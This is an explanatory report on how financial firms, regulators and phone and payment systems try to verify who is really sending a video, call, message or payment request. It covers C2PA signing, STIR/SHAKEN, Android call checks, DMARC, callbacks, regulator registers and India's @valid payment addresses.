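Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that these weaknesses lie in the C2PA standard itself. The team, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency, advises against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses, including financial disclosures.

They examined the written specification, a selection of checking tools, and the conformance programme through which C2PA certifies products. They used formal methods to analyse the specification. An analyst precisely describes the protocol and an attacker who can intercept, replace and recombine messages, then uses software to search for sequences of events that break a stated goal. The method can find attacks that testers wouldn't think to try, but it covers only what the analyst has modelled.

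C2PA claims two security goals, and the researchers added three that they consider essential. They found that C2PA meets none of the five.

| Goal | Origin | Main failure reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tools can detect tampering with the manifest | Claimed by C2PA | Tools may accept signatures from keys known to be compromised |
| Tools can detect changes to the covered parts of the file | Claimed by C2PA | The same |
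| The signer and the tool agree on the time of signing | Added | An attacker can replace the timestamp unnoticed |
| Certified tools agree about the same file | Added | One tool reports a file as valid and another as invalid |
| Tools can detect any change to the file | Added | An attacker can edit the excluded parts |

The formal analysis found that an attacker can remove a signature's timestamp and attach another, because the timestamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp. For a market announcement, the date can matter as much as the words. Suppose a chief executive truthfully said last year that a fund was open for withdrawals. With a new timestamp, the same clip could mislead investors after the fund had closed. The researchers suggest putting a timestamped statement inside the signed data. Until tools do that, the chief executive could say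 the date aloud in the recording.

The revocation finding matters most because it affects all five goals. C2PA makes checking for revocation optional, partly to protect privacy. The permitted method queries the issuer about a single certificate, which could reveal to the issuer what somebody is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that a tool could reveal much less by downloading a full list of revoked certificates, but the standard forbids this. Their argument seems stronger, particularly in finance, because few clients would mind an issuer learning that someone had checked a brokerage's public video, while trusting a video signed with a stolen key could cost them their savings.

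The evidence comes from the Nikon case, in which the researchers date the actual revocation to November 2025. Months later, Adobe's inspection tool still reported Horshack's image as validly signed, while another certified tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither report mentioned the revocation.

Their example of an excluded section is the location data in photographs from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which the phone leaves unsigned so that people can remove it for privacy. The researchers changed the location, and a certified tool displayed the false one without a warning. They also found that signed files can stop validating because time has passed. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot programme passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had altered it. By comparison, one US rule requires firms to keep certain financial records for 25 months.

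No example in the researchers' summary shows an attacker altering the signed picture or sound without misusing a trusted key. The researchers describe the underlying cryptography as well tested and criticize how C2PA assembled it. The statement that C2PA fails the two goals it claims to meet therefore depends heavily on compromised keys, and C2PA never promised to meet the other three. The fraudster in the brokerage example still couldn't put new words into the signed video, but he could change its apparent date or use a stolen key to sign a new video.

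Krawetz, the second author, is a longstanding critic who, according to Goedecke, seems to have led the opposition to C2PA. But anyone with the files and tools can repeat most of these tests, and Horshack demonstrated the Nikon fault independently.

C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the analysis, but Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. They say that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

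Opinions also differ on the conformance programme. C2PA says the programme holds products and certificate issuers accountable and gives the public confidence in their security. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, see it as a foundation for reliable checks. The security analysts say that certification relies largely on companies' own reports and is done without examining source code. The two tools that gave conflicting verdicts on Horshack's image had both passed certification, which supports the critics.

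### Limits that better engineering will not remove

The brokerage's signature, like the dishonest adviser's, would still be valid if its chief executive were lying about withdrawals. But a signature can make a firm easier to hold responsible, because the firm can't plausibly dismiss its own signed statement as a deepfake. That helps a regulator or a court after the loss more than it helps a client beforehand.

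A fraudster can also post the brokerage's signed video, unaltered, above a link to a clone of its website. A client who checked the signature would correctly learn that the brokerage had made the video, but the signature doesn't cover the page around it.

A missing signature is weak evidence that a message is fake when much genuine material also lacks one. In C2PA's own explainer, the answer to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials begins with "Maybe", and a small calculation shows why it can't be firmer. Suppose fakes never carry a brokerage's signature, and a client thinks there is a 10% chance that a video of its chief executive is fake. If the firm signs every video but only 30% of the genuine copies in circulation still have a valid manifest, finding no signature raises her estimate to about 14%. If 99% of genuine copies kept their signatures, her estimate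 would rise to about 92%.

One firm could get close to the second figure without waiting for others by publishing important announcements only through its own website or app, signing all of them, and having the app block anything unsigned. Clients would have to learn that a clip on social media doesn't count as an announcement. Firms that couldn't keep up would be at a disadvantage. Young and colleagues expect people to grow more sceptical of unsigned material as signing spreads, which could harm an honest adviser who has never heard of C2PA. The standard is free to use, but obtaining certificates and protecting keys still takes money and skill.

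Signing is harder to apply to live conversation. C2PA's definition of an asset includes data streams as well as finished files, so a firm might sign a one-way webcast. That would not have helped the employee at Arup or the New York victims, who were on live calls and had no reason to expect a signed file.

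## Verifying live calls, messages and instructions

A live call leaves no finished file to sign. Software could sign the audio in short pieces while the adviser talks, but phone networks compress audio in transit, so the hashes would no longer match. Chat apps come closer to verifying the sender. WhatsApp's encryption, for example, ties each message to the account that sent it, but anyone with a phone number can open an account and claim to be a fund manager.

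So the client has to check the channel or the request instead of the content. Checking the channel means verifying that the call or message really comes from the firm's number, phone or address. Checking the request means confirming it out of band. Most of the new technology deals with channels.

### Signed phone numbers

Caller ID is easy to fake because the caller's own equipment can supply the number that appears on the recipient's screen. Displaying a different number, known as "spoofing", can be legitimate. A brokerage whose advisers call from dozens of lines may show its main number for all of them, so phone companies can't block every call that displays a number other than that of the line it came from.

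STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards under which phone companies sign the displayed number. US companies have had to use it in the internet-based parts of their networks since June 2021, with some exceptions, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2024), an order from the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a later set of proposals, describes how it works:

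1. The company that puts the call on the network writes a short record containing the caller's number, its own name and a grade of A, B or C.
2. It signs the record and sends it with the message that sets up the call, along with the location of its public key.
3. The recipient's phone company uses the key to check the record, and can take the result into account when it decides whether to block or label the call.

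An A attestation means the signing company knows its customer and has verified that the customer may use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified their right to use the number. A C usually means it has no relationship with the caller, as when it passes on a call from abroad.

A correctly assigned A-level attestation confirms that the caller may use the displayed phone number, but it doesn't tell the client who is calling. The certificate behind it names only a phone company. A fraudster who rents a number legitimately and displays it accurately therefore qualifies for an A-level attestation, even if he is using a cloned voice.

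Undeserved A grades are also common. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls (automated calls that play a recording) in which a cloned voice imitated Joe Biden, then the president. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance about the numbers. The FCC also cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half carried an A or a B. A company that gives a B isn't vouching for the number, so that figure overstates how often the signing companies were wrong, but spoofed bank calls clearly get through with good grades.

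The grade still carries some information. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) draws on data from hundreds of phone companies that use the vendor's software. Robocalls made up 1.6% of the calls graded A and 7.8% of those graded C. These rates may not hold for live callers who impersonate brokers, since their calls don't count as robocalls.

Only 54.8% of the calls in that data arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus has seen. Older networks cannot carry the signature, so a call can lose it along the way. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) says that 85% of calls between the largest US carriers were signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% of calls between smaller ones. Because so many legitimate calls are unsigned, a missing signature is little reason for suspicion.

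In its 2026 document, the FCC proposed writing the grades into its rules, with specific tests for awarding them. An earlier proposal, from October 2025, would require phone companies that show customers an A grade to show the caller's verified name too, which is closer to what a bank's customer wants to know. In November 2026, the FCC also adopted new certification requirements for internet phone companies that want direct access to US numbers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. All of these measures concern the telephone network, which doesn't carry WhatsApp calls or video meetings like Arup's.

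### Asking the bank's app

A bank can know which customers its staff are phoning, so its app can tell a customer whether a call is from the bank. Revolut (2026), an online bank with 12 million customers in the UK, introduced a banner that shows whether the caller is from Revolut. It appears when a customer opens the app during a call, including a call in another voice app. If the caller is not from Revolut, the customer can tap the banner for steps to report the fraud and protect her account. The banner is active for iPhone customers, but Android users have to switch it on.

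The banner is well timed. A fraudster who wants a bank transfer will often need the customer to open the app, so she sees the banner just before she pays. But she has to interpret it herself, and a prepared caller can explain it away. If he claims to be a police officer or her investment adviser, she would expect to read that she isn't speaking to Revolut.

With verified financial calls, the customer has nothing to notice. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announced the feature in May. It works in the background:

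1. The customer installs her bank's app and signs in.
2. A call arrives that appears to come from the bank.
3. Android queries the app to find out whether the bank is calling her.
4. If it is, the call continues. If the app confirms that it isn't, Android ends the call.

A bank can also list numbers that it uses only to receive calls. If an incoming call displays one of these numbers, Android ends it without querying the app. Android Authority's *Google's building a better way for Android to protect more of you* (2026) notes that phone networks are already supposed to block such calls but miss some.

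The feature runs on Android 11 and later. Google named Revolut and two Brazilian banks, Itaú and Nubank, as launch partners, and more have joined since. One of the later partners, Banco do Brasil, said that working with Google had already brought "meaningful results" in stopping fraudulent calls, but gave no figures in its statement (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*). The best-known figure attached to the launch, $980 million in annual losses, measures the size of the problem rather than the feature's effect. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) attributes the figure to Europol.

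Google gives two accounts of when Android ends a call. In the May announcement, Android ends it when the app confirms that nobody at the bank is calling. On Google's help page *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*, Android ends it when the bank can't confirm that the call is genuine. The difference would matter when the phone has no data connection, because the app may get no answer. The first rule would then let a spoofed call through, while the second could cut off a genuine call about card fraud.

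The larger gap is that the check seems to start from the displayed number. A caller who rings from an unrelated mobile and claims to work in Nubank's security team probably never triggers it. Someone posing as an adviser, a FINRA executive or a chief executive probably doesn't either, unless he spoofs a participating bank's number. The check also doesn't cover customers who bank through a browser, because Android has no app to query, or iPhone owners, who don't have the feature.

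The check should still help a good deal where it applies. Displaying the bank's own number is one of the most persuasive things a fraudster can do, and the check prevents this without requiring the customer to stay calm. Fraudsters will presumably switch to other numbers, but a call from an unknown mobile is easier to doubt.

Some Android protections depend on what the customer does during a call, not on whom the caller claims to be. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes one that applies when she opens a participating financial app while sharing her screen with someone whose number isn't in her contacts. The phone shows a warning and makes her wait 30 seconds before she can continue. Google says a UK pilot helped thousands of people end potentially costly calls, but it doesn't report how many warnings were shown, so readers can't calculate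 a success rate. Most major UK banks now take part, and JPMorganChase and Cash App joined a US pilot.

In October, Google extended a related feature, which hides login fields and payment screens during screen sharing, from apps to web pages in Chrome. *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Android will also stop people from turning on developer options, a menu of advanced settings, while they are on a call with an unknown contact. The fake adviser in the opening example only reads out an account number, which triggers none of these protections.

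### Asking a contact's phone

Advisers and chief executives don't have banking apps that can confirm their calls, but their phones can do something similar. In June 2026 Google launched fake call detection, which *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) presents as a defence against voice clones. When a saved contact calls, the contact's phone sends a silent confirmation over RCS, the successor to ordinary text messaging. If none arrives, the recipient's phone queries the contact's phone. If the contact's phone replies that it isn't making a call, the recipient sees a warning to hang up.

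This doesn't depend on the caller's voice, so even a flawless clone doesn't help the caller. But Android leaves the call connected, and it is up to the recipient to heed the warning.

Google's check for spoofed calls from contacts works only if both people have Google's phone and messaging apps, RCS, and Android 12 or later. Pixel phones got the feature first. Mehta (2026), in *Samsung's Phone app could start checking if calls from contacts are being spoofed*, found unfinished code for a similar Samsung feature, which Samsung may never release. This "Caller device check" uses up to 48 bytes of data per call and keeps the user's contacts on their phone.

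An adviser who calls from a desk phone or an iPhone can't send the confirmation. A phone that is switched off can't answer the query, so a fraudster who waits until the adviser is on a flight probably wouldn't trigger a warning. He can also avoid the check by calling from a different number and giving a reason, as the Ferrari caller did. If he has stolen the adviser's unlocked phone, his call will pass the check. The feature looks most useful inside a company that gives all its staff the same type of phone and tells them never to accept an excuse about a new number.

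### Email from a lookalike address

Email has had comparable protection for more than a decade. A mail server will transmit a message with any sender's address on it, so domain owners publish records that let the receiving server check the message. The SPF record lists the servers that may send mail for the domain. DKIM adds a signature to the message, and the owner publishes the matching public key. DMARC requires at least one of these two checks to pass for the domain in the "From" line, which is the address the reader sees. It also lets the owner tell receiving servers whether to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

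FINRA's real domain is finra.org. The emails that FINRA warns of, from lookalikes such as "@finra.eu" and "@finrarec.com", try to obtain investors' account details, transaction histories and crypto wallets. DMARC would treat four emails as follows:

| Address in the "From" line | Who sends it | DMARC result |
|---|---|---|
| finra.org | FINRA | Pass |
| finra.org | A fraudster, from his own server | Fail; the receiving server rejects it if FINRA's record asks for that |
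| finra.eu | A fraudster who controls that domain and has set up its records | Pass |
| finra.org | A fraudster who has broken into an employee's mailbox | Pass |

The message from finra.eu passes DMARC because it does come from finra.eu. Like the padlock on a clone firm's website, this result is accurate but doesn't show that the sender is who it claims to be. Many phones also show only the sender's name, which DMARC doesn't check, so a message from any address can appear to come from "FINRA Investor Protection".

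Gmail can also display a company's logo beside its messages through a standard called Brand Indicators for Message Identification, which FutureFive Australia mentions. The company must pass DMARC and obtain a certificate for the logo. A fraudster using finra.eu would struggle to get FINRA's logo certified, but his message would still arrive without a logo, as many legitimate emails do.

A company can close part of this gap for its own staff. Its mail system can hold messages from newly registered domains, or from domains that differ by a letter or two from its own or its suppliers'. This machine-enforced check catches a fake chief executive whose address ends in ".co" instead of ".com". It does not stop an intruder who has broken into the real chief executive's mailbox, and who can read old threads, wait for a real invoice and reply with new bank details.

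### Verified accounts and badges

A badge on a social or messaging account means the platform checked something at some point, but what it checked varies. LinkedIn can confirm that a user controls an email address at a named employer. X sells its blue tick with a subscription and uses other colours for organisations and governments. WhatsApp offers a badge to subscribing businesses whose details its owner, Meta, has checked. RCS for Business lets a company send texts under a verified name and logo. SecurityBrief UK's *Google rolls out fake call detection on Android phones* (2026) lists it among Google's anti-fraud measures.

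None of these badges means that a regulator has authorised the holder to sell investments. Criminals can also take over an account that has a badge. In January 2024 they obtained a replacement SIM card for the phone number linked to the SEC's account on X, took over the account and posted that the SEC had approved bitcoin exchange-traded funds. The price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 once the SEC corrected the post. An investor who had checked that the account was the SEC's would have been more likely to believe the false post.

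The badge doesn't cover a conversation that moves to another service. Suppose an investor finds a real adviser's verified LinkedIn profile, then chats on WhatsApp with someone who uses the same name and photograph. The badge doesn't show that the WhatsApp account belongs to the adviser. A firm can help by telling clients which services its advisers use and that advisers never ask clients to switch to another. This costs almost nothing and gives clients a rule they can apply however friendly the adviser seems.

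### Calling back

Checking the request avoids most of these problems because it doesn't depend on how the message arrived. If the client in the opening example hangs up and calls the number on an old statement, she reaches the real firm, however convincing the face on her screen was.

To defeat a call-back, the fraudster has to control either the firm's number or the way the client finds it. The second is much easier. The client may take the number from the fraudster's email, a clone firm's website or the first search result. If the firm itself is a sham, a call to its official number will reach an accomplice.

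A broker can also call a client to confirm an emailed instruction to sell her shares. This check can fail if a fraudster has already persuaded her to dial a code that forwards her calls, because he can then answer the broker himself, perhaps in a clone of her voice. Pogorelec reports that Android will warn users before such a code takes effect and will stop apps from turning on forwarding in the background, starting with Pixel and other select phones in early December 2026.

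When a client calls her adviser back to verify a payment request, she should read out the amount and the account number, because an adviser who is asked only "did you call me?" may say yes while thinking of an earlier call. She also needs a rule that no answer means no payment, even if the fund supposedly closes at five. Otherwise, a fraudster can get around the check by calling when the adviser is unavailable.

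### A phrase agreed in advance

Like the Ferrari executive's question about a book, a phrase agreed in advance works against a perfect voice clone. The phrase can be short. If an adviser and client pick two words at random from a list of 2,000, there are four million possible pairs, and an impostor gets perhaps two guesses before the client hangs up. A question about a favourite football team is far weaker, because there may be only a dozen plausible answers and the right one may be on social media.

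The client must make the caller give the phrase. If a fake adviser rings and says, "For security, could you give me our phrase first?", many people will, and he can then use it to pose as the client to the real adviser. A fraudster can also relay the conversation by ringing the client as the adviser while an accomplice rings the adviser as the client. When the client asks for the phrase, the accomplice asks the real adviser for it and passes back the answer. Calling the adviser back prevents this, because the client then reaches the adviser directly.

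Two people who use a secret phrase to verify each other on calls should replace it after each use, because anyone listening will have heard it. They shouldn't agree on it by email, where an intruder could find it. A phrase is also harder to keep secret in a larger group. A chief executive might be able to keep one secret with the four people who can release large payments, but not with 3,000 employees.

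The agreed phrase authenticates the person but does not protect the instruction. If the chief executive gives the right phrase and then the account details follow by email, an intruder in the mailbox can still change those details.

### A second approver and a waiting period

Requiring two people to approve a payment forces a fraudster to deceive both, but the added protection depends on whether they judge the request independently. Suppose each would spot a particular fake 60% of the time. If they judge independently, both miss it 16% of the time. If the second approver signs because the first says she has just spoken to the chief executive, the fraud succeeds about 40% of the time, as it would with one approver.

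Fraudsters can remove that independence by inviting both approvers to the same fake meeting. The second approver is safer staying off the calls, as the New York investment firm's operations department probably did. A second approver who phones the supposed requester directly adds more protection than one who rereads the first approver's form. The payment system also has to enforce the rule, because a chief executive, or someone who sounds like him, can waive a policy. Very small firms often have nobody to act as the second person, and most private investors would have to ask a relative or friend, which the fraudster tells them not to do.

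A waiting period before the first payment to a new account takes away the urgency that fake executives use to pressure people. A bank or a company's payment software can enforce the wait without knowing anything about the caller. Revolut offers a mode that delays transfers, though it designed the mode to protect people from street robbers who force them to pay.

A company can exempt genuine urgent payments from the waiting period, but each exemption gives fraudsters a type of request to imitate. A fraudster can also plan around the wait by having the victim send a small sum a week earlier, so that the account is no longer new when the large payment goes out. A day's delay does little to protect an investor who has spent two months in a group chat, because she will still trust the adviser the next day. The fraudster may even benefit from the delay, since he can tell her to expect it and seem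 more knowledgeable when it happens.

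## Registers, verified payment accounts and checked advertisers

An investor who has just met an adviser online has no old statement with a phone number to call. Regulators tell her to look him up on an official register before she sends money. The register shows whether the person he claims to be is authorised, but not whether he is that person.

### What a register search establishes

In the United States, BrokerCheck covers brokerage firms and the people who work for them, and links to the SEC's database of investment advisers, the Investment Adviser Public Disclosure site. In Britain, the FCA's register lists authorised firms, and the FCA's simpler Firm Checker shows whether a firm is authorised and has permission for the service it offers.

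A BrokerCheck report gives a broker's employer, branch address, qualifications and disciplinary history. According to FINRA's *BrokerCheck FAQ*, the data come from forms that professionals, firms and regulators complete. Registered people and firms generally have 30 days to report a change, and it usually appears on the next business day after they report it.

BrokerCheck also lists firms that used to be registered, so a user has to open a firm's report and read its registrations section to see whether it is still authorised. A clean record may also be incomplete, because brokers do not have to report every complaint and courts can order some entries removed.

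The SEC's database can mislead in a similar way because it includes "exempt reporting advisers", which file much less information than registered advisers and typically manage private funds for clients other than ordinary savers. FINRA advises investors to treat a direct approach from one as a red flag.

A register search can expose someone who invents credentials, as it would have exposed the supposed financial adviser in the fake footballer case, but not a fraudster who uses another person's credentials.

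### A clone that passes the search

SEC's *Beware of Fraudsters Impersonating Investment Professionals and Firms*, an investor alert issued with the FBI, describes a civil case against three people named Onyeachonam, Asiegbu and Nweke-Eze. The SEC alleges that they built websites in the names of real registered professionals. For an investor, the fraud would have unfolded roughly like this:

1. In the comments under a YouTube video, apparent customers praise an adviser by name. The defendants wrote the comments.
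2. She searches for the name and finds a website about him, which the defendants also made.
3. Someone on LinkedIn or in a group chat encourages her to research the adviser.
4. She looks him up on BrokerCheck. His record is there, with a registration number and an employment history, because he exists.
5. The "adviser" has her open an account at a crypto platform, buy bitcoin and send it to an address he supplies, supposedly to fund her share trading.
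6. A fake platform shows large profits, and the usual demands for fees follow when she tries to withdraw them.

Step 4 helps the fraudster, which is why he invites the investor to look at BrokerCheck. Everything she reads there is true, and she found it herself on an official site, so she is likely to trust it more than anything he could have sent her.

An investor may learn little from a register search. In an invented example, 100 strangers approach investors online as advisers. Forty use made-up names, 50 copy real advisers and ten are genuine. Register searches eliminate the 40 with made-up names, and only ten of the remaining 60 are genuine. Passing the search therefore raises the chance that an adviser is genuine from 10% to about 17%, though the investor probably feels much surer than that.

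Calling the firm on the number in its Form CRS would also rule out nearly all of the 50 clones. The SEC says investors can find a genuine copy of the form by searching for the firm on Investor.gov, opening its details and then its "Relationship Summary". If the adviser has mentioned a custodian or partner bank, FINRA suggests confirming that with the other institution too.

The SEC also advises people to be suspicious of anyone who refuses to talk by phone or video, or to meet, though it warns that some fraudsters will impersonate a professional even in person.

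| Who is contacting the investor | Register search | Call to the firm's registered number |
|---|---|---|
| Someone using an invented name | Finds nothing | No number to call |
| A clone of a real adviser | Finds a genuine record | The real firm denies the contact |
| A sham firm that has registered itself | Finds a genuine record | An accomplice may answer |
| A dishonest adviser at a real firm | Finds a genuine record | The firm confirms that he works there |

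The FCA warns that a fraudster running a clone firm may claim the details on its register are out of date. It tells investors to call its helpline if this happens.

The adviser whose name a clone uses is best placed to notice it, but FINRA says that in most cases he doesn't know it exists. BrokerCheck doesn't tell professionals when somebody looks them up. FINRA has good reason to keep searches private, since an investor might not want her broker to know she was checking on him. But it could warn a professional when searches for his name jump from two a month to 200, without revealing who made them.

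### Putting signing keys on the register

A clone succeeds because he can copy everything in the public record. A regulator could change that by publishing each adviser's public key beside his registration number, while the adviser kept the private key on his phone. A client's app could then test anyone who claimed to be him:

1. The app looks up the public key under the adviser's registration number.
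2. It sends the caller a random number.
3. The real adviser's phone signs the random number together with the phone number or account he is using.
4. The app checks the signature against the published key, and compares the signed phone number or account with the one contacting the client.

The random number prevents a fraudster from replaying an old signature. Including the phone number stops the relay trick that works against agreed phrases, because the signed answer would identify the real adviser's line.

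Issuing signing keys to registrants would also supply the list of trusted financial signers that signed video lacks. But a sham firm that managed to register would receive a key too. Regulators would have to handle lost phones and job changes for a very large number of people, and make revocations take effect faster than Nikon's did. A scammer could still tell an investor who had never heard of the scheme that the app was down.

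No regulator appears to have proposed this for the registers that investors use, but European payment firms already do something similar among themselves. Under the EU's open banking rules, a company that wants access to a customer's bank account has to identify itself to the bank with a certificate containing its authorisation number and its regulator's name. The bank's software can refuse the connection if the certificate is missing or invalid, so the customer doesn't have to check anything.

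### India's reserved payment addresses

India's markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), ties a payment address to a registration, much as the scheme above would tie a signing key to one.

Indians make many of their payments through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which sends money to an address such as name@bank. The part after the @ sign is a "handle", which the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), the operator of UPI, allocates. SEBI's *Adoption of Standardised, Validated and Exclusive UPI IDs for Payment Collection* (2025) reserves a family of handles beginning "@valid" for registered firms that take money from investors. A firm obtains an address in this way:

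1. It applies through SEBI's portal for a username based on its registered business name or trademark.
2. The portal adds a suffix for the firm's category, such as "brk" for a stockbroker, "mf" for a mutual fund, "ia" for an investment adviser or "ra" for a research analyst. There are ten categories.
3. The firm's bank checks the application against SEBI's records and issues the address.

Only banks on an approved list, which had 52 names in June 2025, can issue these addresses. Citigroup publishes one for its Indian brokerage: citigroup.globalmarketsipl.brk@validhdfc. The ending "@validhdfc" shows that HDFC Bank issued it.

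A fraudster can copy Citigroup's name, logo and registration number, but would have to get past both SEBI's portal and a bank to get an "@valid" address. Software enforces this check, with some human work at the bank, and the check doesn't depend on the investor.

When an investor pays an "@valid" address, her payment app shows a white thumbs-up inside a green triangle on the confirmation screen. She is supposed to take a missing triangle as a warning. The app can't block payments without one, because it can't detect that a transfer to an unfamiliar name is meant as an investment.

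The address is easy to misread. A fraudster might use an ordinary address with "valid" before the @ sign, where the word means nothing. Even SEBI's circular gives its example broker as "abc.brk" in one place and "abc.bkr" in another, although the official suffix is "brk".

The triangle is much easier to recognise, but SEBI puts the thumbs-up in two places, the payment app's confirmation screen and the middle of the firm's QR code, and the first deserves more trust. A fraudster can't alter the app's screen from a distance, but anyone can paste a thumbs-up into a QR code that leads to his own account. SEBI (2025) said at the launch that the QR code assures investors they are paying a registered firm, but only the confirmation screen can do that.

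The suffix can also reveal a deceptive payment request. Advisers and research analysts use their addresses to collect fees, so an investor has reason to worry if asked to send trading capital to an address ending in "ra", even if the green triangle appears.

Registered firms must offer these addresses, but investors can pay by bank transfer or cheque instead. UPI payments into the securities market are capped at 500,000 rupees a day, so investors have to make larger payments by methods that don't show the triangle.

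### Checking a bank account before paying

SEBI Check is meant to cover those routes. An investor enters either a UPI address or a bank account number and branch code, and the tool shows whether the account belongs to a registered firm. This takes more effort than looking for a triangle, but it works for transfers of any size and before any money moves.

For the first ten months the tool had a serious gap. NSE's *Clarification regarding implementation of "@valid" UPI IDs* (2026), a circular from the National Stock Exchange of India, explains that only bank accounts linked to an "@valid" address appeared in it. If a broker had several genuine accounts for receiving client money but had linked only one, an investor who checked any of the others would not have found it.

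An account's absence from a register, like a missing signature, is weak evidence of fraud while many genuine accounts are also absent. Suppose fraudulent accounts never appear in the register, and an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular account is fraudulent. If a quarter of genuine accounts are also missing, not finding the account raises her estimate to only 31%.

In August 2026, SEBI told firms to link every account into which ordinary investors pay money to its own "@valid" address. Brokers, mutual funds and firms that hold securities for investors had until 6 September, and advisers and research analysts had until 6 October. Firms can leave the address switched off for UPI payments. After the deadline, they should take investors' money only into accounts that the tool can verify.

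The rule doesn't cover the holding accounts of payment aggregators, companies that process online payments for other businesses. A fraudster could tell an investor that her payment is going through one of these accounts, which would explain why SEBI Check doesn't recognise it.

### How far the Indian scheme has spread

The addresses and SEBI Check went live on 1 October 2025. SEBI announced that day that all mutual funds had adopted the addresses, along with major brokers serving over 90% of investors. The 90% figure counts investors who had a participating broker, whether or not they paid through the new address or noticed the triangle.

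Advisers and analysts were further behind, which matters because fraudsters often pose as them in group chats. Two days before the launch, Tiwari reported in *Sebi's Valid UPI rollout faces hurdles as advisors struggle with handles* that, by an industry estimate, nearly 25% of investment advisers had no validated address. Some had names on SEBI's portal that didn't match their bank records. Others had collected fees in personal savings accounts, and their banks now required a current account. Several banks were not on the approved list, and staff at many branches knew little about the scheme.

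Brokers also complain about cost. A 2026 rule puts a 0.02% charge on securities-market payments made through UPI, according to Kumar's *SEBI To Review Stockbrokers’ Concerns Over New UPI MDR Charges*. That is 100 rupees on the largest permitted daily payment, and brokers must pay the charge even when a client moves money and then doesn't trade. This gives them a reason to steer clients towards bank transfers, where clients lose the green triangle.

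SEBI does not appear to have published 2026 figures for payments to "@valid" addresses, searches on SEBI Check or fraud prevented. The national statistics can't fill the gap. BOOM's *UPI Fraud Cases and Losses Rise Over Five Years* gives government figures for UPI fraud of every kind:

| Financial year (from April) | Cases | Amount involved |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 1.342 million | 10.87 billion rupees |
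| 2024–25 | 1.264 million | 9.81 billion rupees |
| 2025–26, to November | 1.064 million | 8.05 billion rupees |

At that pace, 2025–26 would have ended with about 1.6 million cases, more than either earlier year. But six of those eight months came before the scheme opened, and most UPI fraud does not involve shares.

Banks reported 144,855 digital payment frauds in 2024–25 and 5,997 in 2025–26, a fall of 96%, according to Kashmir Life's *Digital Payment Frauds Touch Rs 4,457 Cr In 11 Years, Govt Says*. The government cautioned that the reporting rules for banks had changed in July 2024, so the fall is very weak evidence of a drop in fraud and no evidence of whether "@valid" works.

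Some frauds would pass these checks or bypass them. If the Ostin scheme had run in India, investors would have seen the green triangle every time they funded their accounts, because the brokers were real and the fraud was in the share they were told to buy. The investors in the YouTube case sent bitcoin to a blockchain address, which no bank or regulator assigns to a named owner.

### Confirming the payee's name

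Other countries use a simpler check of whether the name the payer types matches the name on the account. Britain's largest banks introduced this service, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. The payer enters a name, sort code and account number, and her bank checks these with the bank that holds the account. She then sees a match, a close match or no match, unless the other bank can't answer. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to offer a similar free check on euro transfers.

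In the opening example, the client might type the name of her adviser's firm and learn that the account belongs to somebody else. That would be a strong warning, but she could normally ignore it and go ahead. The fraudster's best way around this check is to give her the account name too. If he tells her to pay "Harbour Nominees, our settlement agent" and an accomplice has opened an account in that name, she gets a match.

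The check therefore works best when the payer already knows whom she means to pay. It should catch an intruder who changes only the bank details on a real supplier's invoice, unless he can also explain the new name. It is much less useful to an investor who learned the payee's name from the fraudster, or to an accounts clerk paying for a takeover she had never heard of. Such checks also tend not to cover payments beyond one country or currency area, and the New York defendants allegedly collected money in Europe, Asia and the Gulf.

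| Check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of Payee and the euro-area check | The account belongs to the person or firm the payer named | Whether the payee is authorised, or is who she thinks it is |
| "@valid" address with the green triangle | A registered firm of a stated type owns the account | Whether the investment is honest |
| SEBI Check | The same, for ordinary bank accounts as well | The same, and the investor has to look it up |

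Evidence on the effect is thin here too. UK Finance, the banking trade body, put losses from payments that victims were tricked into making at £456 million in 2019, before the check launched in Britain, and £583 million in 2021, after it. Fraudsters still found plenty of ways to operate, but the rise doesn't show that the check failed, because the pandemic moved much of life and crime online in between.

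### Checking who pays for the advert

A fraudster may have had two months to prepare an investor for the warning she sees when she reaches a payment screen. A platform could stop him earlier by refusing to run financial adverts for anyone who isn't on a register.

Since September 2021, Google has required advertisers of financial services in Britain to show that the FCA has authorised them or that they qualify for an exemption. Meta, Microsoft and Twitter promised similar policies that December. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 places a duty on the largest services to keep fraudulent adverts from their users, and leaves the details to codes of practice from Ofcom, the communications regulator. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on payment rules that would make very large platforms and search engines check that financial advertisers are authorised.

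These checks are also vulnerable to cloning. Meta began asking financial advertisers in Australia for their licence details in 2025, but licence numbers are public, so a fraudster can copy one. The number is useful only if the platform also confirms that the advertiser is the licence holder.

SEBI's approach is stronger on this point. In 2025 it told registered firms to set up their advertising accounts on Google and Meta with the email address and mobile number recorded on its portal. A platform that sends a code to those contacts is in effect calling the firm back on its registered details, a check investors rarely have time to make. This check depends on accurate records, and SEBI's payments circular separately requires firms to keep the same details up to date.

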